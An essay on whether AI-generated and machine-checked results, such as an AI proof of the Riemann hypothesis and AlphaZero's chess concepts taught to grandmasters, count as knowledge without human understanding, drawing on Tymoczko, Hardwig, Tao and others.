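In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem as proved must also accept that some mathematical knowledge rests on experiment. Before Appel and Haken's proof, he said, mathematicians could check any proof by reasoning through each step. Nobody could do that for the computer's part of this one. Mathematicians believed it because a computer had produced the result and they had evidence that such computers were reliable, much as a physicist trusts an instrument.

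Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who have a genius called Simon among them. They trust Simon so much that when his arguments become too long to follow, they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought the words "by computer" played much the same role on Earth, except that people had better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon.

Critics replied that mathematics had always been empirical in this sense. Someone reading page 90 of a proof relies on her memory of page 3 and on calculations she did on paper last week. A later reply is that people don't have to trust the program that found a proof, as long as it produces a complete formal proof that a small program can check, whereas Simon left sceptical Martians nothing to check.

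I think a weaker version of Tymoczko's point survives. "The checker accepted this file" is still a claim about what happened inside a machine, and Lean's kernel bug of July 2026 showed that such a claim can be true even when the file proves nothing. But repeating a calculation only tests the machine, because a correct calculation can't come out differently, whereas repeating a physics experiment may show that nature behaves differently the second time. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) says that earlier technological challenges moved mathematical standards towards those of natural science, which accepts both theoretical argument and well-conducted experiments.

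*Proofs Versus Experiments* reports that some of the first critics of the four-colour proof disliked its apparent lack of structure and elegance, a complaint that had little to do with certainty. Fifty years later, Cook writes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that everyone is satisfied the theorem is true, but that nobody has a proof that shows a reader why four colours are enough.

### Must a proof be intelligible?

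De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible because it is meant to give a mathematician her own reasons to believe a theorem, rather than somebody's word for it. In practice she trusts colleagues about areas outside her expertise, but in principle she can check everything herself. To do this she must be able to grasp the argument, and other people must be able to share it with her. According to the article's introduction, AI "proofs" have not met this standard.

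This account fits the way mathematicians treat arguments written in prose. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted papers, totalling more than 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Few specialists could follow them, and in 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix identified a step that they said didn't work. A journal published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists remained unconvinced. When an author can't explain a prose argument to other experts, those experts have good reason to suspect a mistake.

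Formal code weakens that connection, because people can check it without understanding it. Alessandro Masullo wrote his 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. The manuscript therefore doesn't prove its theorem, even though a person wrote it for people to read, whereas the code that nobody has read in full does prove its own theorem.

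De Toffoli and Duede could answer that Masullo's text isn't a proof either, because other people examined it and found the gap. But their phrase "in principle" is a problem whether it is read loosely or strictly. If a proof only has to be something a person could check in principle, the Lean code qualifies, because it is public and every step follows a simple rule. Requiring that a person be able to check it in a working lifetime would put some accepted theorems in doubt too. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers, and hardly anyone has read them all.

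The question is partly about wording. Mathematicians could agree to call the Riemann hypothesis "verified" and save "proved" for when somebody can explain it. They already rely on the hypothesis, and they would still have to decide whether to continue.

### Knowing things on trust

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, questioned the idea that a person must have the evidence herself to know something. His central example was a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. They had examined millions of photographs, and many of them couldn't have said how a particular number in the report was obtained. Hardwig thought that either a physicist can know the result without possessing the evidence, or the team knows it and none of its members do. Rejecting both would mean denying that much of modern science is knowledge.

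*Group agency and epistemic dependency* suggests that a group and an individual who relies on it can both know something. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts Hardwig's point about dependence but rejects his claim that the person who depends on an expert has no evidence. An expert's word is evidence, because otherwise physicists who relied on each other's word would have no evidence to pass on to the rest of us. Similarly, a mathematician who has read the reports of the Riemann checks has evidence for the theorem, even if she has never opened the code.

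However, Hardwig's example only partly supports counting machine results as knowledge. Each part of that experiment had a team member who understood it, so together the team understood the whole. But nobody can yet explain the central arithmetic estimate in the Riemann proof.

### Reliability without understanding

In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that a gap like this need not matter for justification. They started from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People were justified in trusting their eyes, for instance, long before anyone knew how eyes worked. Durán and Formanek applied this to computer simulations, and listed four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

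- Its programmers have tested the code, and compared its results with known solutions or with measurements.
- The results hold up when researchers vary the assumptions.
- Similar methods have a good record.
- Experts have judged the model and its results.

With enough such evidence, they held, people can be justified in believing a result even though the process is epistemically opaque to everybody.

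Any reliabilist has difficulty saying which process has to be reliable. Suppose AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein unlike any that laboratories have measured. This event can be described as "AlphaFold predicting a protein's shape", a process with an excellent record, or as "AlphaFold predicting the shape of a very unfamiliar protein", a process whose record may be much worse. Someone who doesn't know how the method works has little basis for deciding which description matters. A proof checker mostly avoids this problem, because a proof of the checker's soundness covers every file the checker could accept, whatever the theorem is about. Durán and Formanek's argument therefore works better for machine-checked proofs than for the simulations they had in mind.

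Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but argue that science also aims at understanding, which a person can't acquire by taking somebody's word. She can learn from a friend that a bridge is safe, but to understand why, she has to grasp the reasons herself.

### Trusting a colleague and trusting a machine

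Scientists have always relied on other people's understanding, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that relying on a machine is different. When one scientist relies on another, somebody still understands the work. Others can question that person, disagree with her and hold her responsible for mistakes, and she can teach students. If no person understands a machine's result, the community has nobody to ask about it.

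They also consider the objection that scientists lose understanding all the time, since few could do by hand what their statistical software does. They answer that in the past the understanding usually passed to specialists and toolmakers, and people still judged the results, but that AI can do the whole job, including the criticism people would otherwise use to find its errors.

In a 1991 paper, Hardwig argued that trusting a colleague means trusting her character. The colleague's readers assume that she is honest, careful and aware of the limits of her competence. Scientific fraud shows that this assumption is sometimes wrong. An AI system has no reputation to lose, and sometimes nobody knows how careful it is.

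Machine checking has one advantage over a colleague's judgement, which is that a sceptic can repeat it on her own computer or with a different proof checker. She can also ask an AI system what a lemma is for, and demand a Lean proof of any mathematical claim in the answer. But Lean can't check whether the answer gives the main idea or a side issue, while a colleague who understands the proof can.

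*Trust in Science*, a handbook chapter, distinguishes opaque from translucent dependence on other people. Dependence is translucent when a person can't do the work herself but can judge some of it. Rubinstein's guide has made mathematicians' dependence on the Riemann code somewhat more translucent, though they still rely on machines for the main inequality. That seems to me enough to know that the theorem is true. Nobody can run a checker on an opaque empirical claim, so not understanding it can weaken the case for believing it at all.

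### Is anything beyond human understanding?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be understood, including any explanation that another kind of mind could produce. Part of his case comes from the theory of computation. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program that a computer can run, so machines differ from her only in speed and memory, and she can increase both with tools.

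Other thinkers believe that human minds have fixed limits. The philosopher Colin McGinn has argued that the way our minds are built prevents us from solving some problems, including how the mind relates to the brain. The linguist Noam Chomsky points out that a rat can't learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however long it trains. He thinks it would be strange if people were the only animals without such a limit.

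Neither argument settles the matter. Somebody could spend centuries doing AlphaFold's arithmetic on paper and learn nothing about proteins, so carrying out a program isn't the same as understanding it. Deutsch recognizes the difference, but he still has to show that people can always find an explanation, which doesn't follow from the theory of computation. The comparison with rats is weak because rats can't write down what they have learned for the next generation or build instruments to help them think. People have used writing and instruments to get past many apparent limits.

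A single case is poor evidence about whether human understanding has fixed limits. If people learn one difficult idea from a machine, this shows only that they could learn that idea, and if they fail, a better teacher may succeed later. A pattern across many ideas would be more informative. Researchers could rank machine-made concepts by how hard they are for other machines to learn, then try to teach them to people in several ways. If people always got stuck at about the same level, however much the teaching improved, this would support fixed limits, whereas a level that kept rising with better teaching would support Deutsch's view that there are none. Even if he is right in principle, nobody alive could master an idea that takes 300 years to learn.

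### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas that it used and people didn't, and to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

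AlphaZero represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers. It also considers many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rated as worse, and looked for a pattern in the numbers that was stronger in the preferred one. Formally, they searched for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

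v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists of numbers for the preferred and the worse continuation. They called each such vector a concept. Other positions that satisfied the same condition served as examples of it.

Most of these concepts were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them. They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right move in the example positions, could learn each concept from a few examples. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently account for those concepts better than human games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original set.

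Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to find the best moves unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
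| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which would provoke Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, and in one continuation this lets White give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move "clever". This player's score for the same concept rose from none out of four to two out of four on new puzzles.

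The evidence is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the standard error can't be below about 0.3 if the changes are whole numbers averaging 0.85, with eight positive, three zero and two negative. The gain may still be more than luck.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may simply have realised that the puzzles called for strange-looking moves, a possibility the researchers raise. When the researchers trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, concept examples helped it much more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have shown whether the concepts themselves mattered.

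*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, called AlphaZero's knowledge "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment can't support such a general claim, because the filter had removed almost everything that another machine couldn't easily learn. No one could put the surviving concepts fully into words either, and the researchers wrote that their descriptions might miss some of the depth. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they did so by studying examples, as apprentices do.

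### The case for rewarding digestion

The mathematician Terence Tao treats understanding a mathematical proof as work that people can do after a machine has checked it. In August, three months before the Riemann proof, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) warned of a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain. Tao argues that mathematicians could once judge progress by the number of problems they solved, because solving a hard problem usually also produced new techniques, trained students and eventually improved the textbooks. AI can now produce the solution without these other benefits.

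He divides problem solving into five stages. Somebody finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and finally the result enters the standard theory with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages. Tao considers the last one the most valuable and the hardest to speed up, so he expects unread proofs to pile up along the way. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and the rewriting of results into standard form. McBurnett describes a similar proposal by Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, who compare credit for theorems to gold in a city where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July.)

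AI can help with the explaining, but Tao finds the results mixed because it tends to dwell on trivial points and say too little about the new ideas. He also worries that its writing is too smooth. In a paper by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled, so they know where to slow down. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through papers that had frustrated him as a young man.

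Tao's rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof incomplete if no person could properly explain it, even if software had verified it. Alpöge would have failed this test on 20 November, because he had not mastered large parts of his own proof. But if he had withheld the code until he mastered them, Rubinstein, Sernau and Holtz would have had nothing to explain or shorten. The rule seems better suited to journals and prizes than to the release of code.

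### Labels for results that nobody can explain

In October 2026, Heidari and Mohseni proposed letting such results into the record but labeling them. Researchers who report a result found by AI would state whether any human can explain why it holds. Heidari and Mohseni call a finding "verified" if people have checked it by accepted methods, and "understood" if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Anyone whose argument relies on a finding nobody understands would have to disclose that. Explaining these findings would count as research in its own right, and would start with those that many other findings depend on or whose failure would do the most harm.

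The label wouldn't stop anyone from using a result. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni prefer a label about understanding to one about how authors used AI, because colleagues can catch a false claim of understanding by questioning the author, but can't see how the author used AI in private.

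A yes-or-no label is too crude for the Riemann proof, since people can explain some parts and not others. McBurnett mentions a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, written with Claude, that lists exactly which steps are taken on trust. A list like that gives readers more information than a label. The rule about reliance would also affect the hundreds of papers that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. For results in Lean, a program could add the notices automatically, because Lean records which theorems each proof uses.

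### Shorter code is not always better understood

In early 2026 the company Math, Inc. used its AI system Gauss to complete formal proofs of the best ways to pack spheres in eight and 24 dimensions. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that the code peaked at 500,000 lines of Lean before Gauss cut it to about 200,000 for both dimensions together. Scientific American reports that the 24-dimensional part has around 120,000 lines.

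Some of the 60% cut may only have removed clutter, without improving understanding. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026) reports that some proofs in Gauss's code for dimension 8 were very complex and ran to hundreds of lines, while others established facts like 4 = 2 + 2 or repeated special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Gauss took the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 in five days, and cutting this to 60,000 was harder than generating the proof. This helps explain why the project's members eventually threw the code away.

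In this case people already understood the mathematics, because Maryna Viazovska had published her eight-dimensional proof in 2016. But they lost a chance to practise formalising some of it. Sidharth Hariharan, who started the formalisation project with Viazovska, told Scientific American that his group had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the work that Gauss finished.

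### What people lose without understanding

People who understand why a method works can use it elsewhere. Within days of Viazovska's eight-dimensional proof, she and four colleagues had adapted it to 24 dimensions. Mathematicians don't yet understand the Riemann proof well enough to do this unaided, but its method has still spread. According to McBurnett, within ten days of the proof's release the company Axiom had extended it to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of larger number systems, assuming three published theorems. That version is closely related to the original problem, and it is too early to know whether anyone, human or machine, will use the method in a distant field.

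Understanding also helps people notice errors that accuracy tests would miss. In the 1990s researchers compared several ways to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was among the most accurate methods. Another system, whose rules people could read, had learned from the same records that asthma *lowered* the risk of dying. Doctors saw that this rule was misleading, because hospitals had treated pneumonia patients with asthma so intensively that more of them survived. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could find it by reading the network, and it would have improved the network's score on old records. The researchers decided that the network was too risky to use on patients.

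People need practice to keep this ability. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without AI assistance. Those with assistance later understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding bugs, and they did not save a significant amount of time.

The pneumonia rule would also have stopped being true once hospitals acted on it, because patients with asthma who were sent home would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. A pattern in data, unlike a theorem, comes with no statement of the conditions under which it holds. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated how many Americans had flu from 45 search terms that a program had picked out of 50 million because they best matched past outbreaks. Nobody had a theory of why those terms worked or what might make them stop working. In early 2013 the service estimated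 about twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the official figures showed. People could detect the error only because the visits were still being counted.
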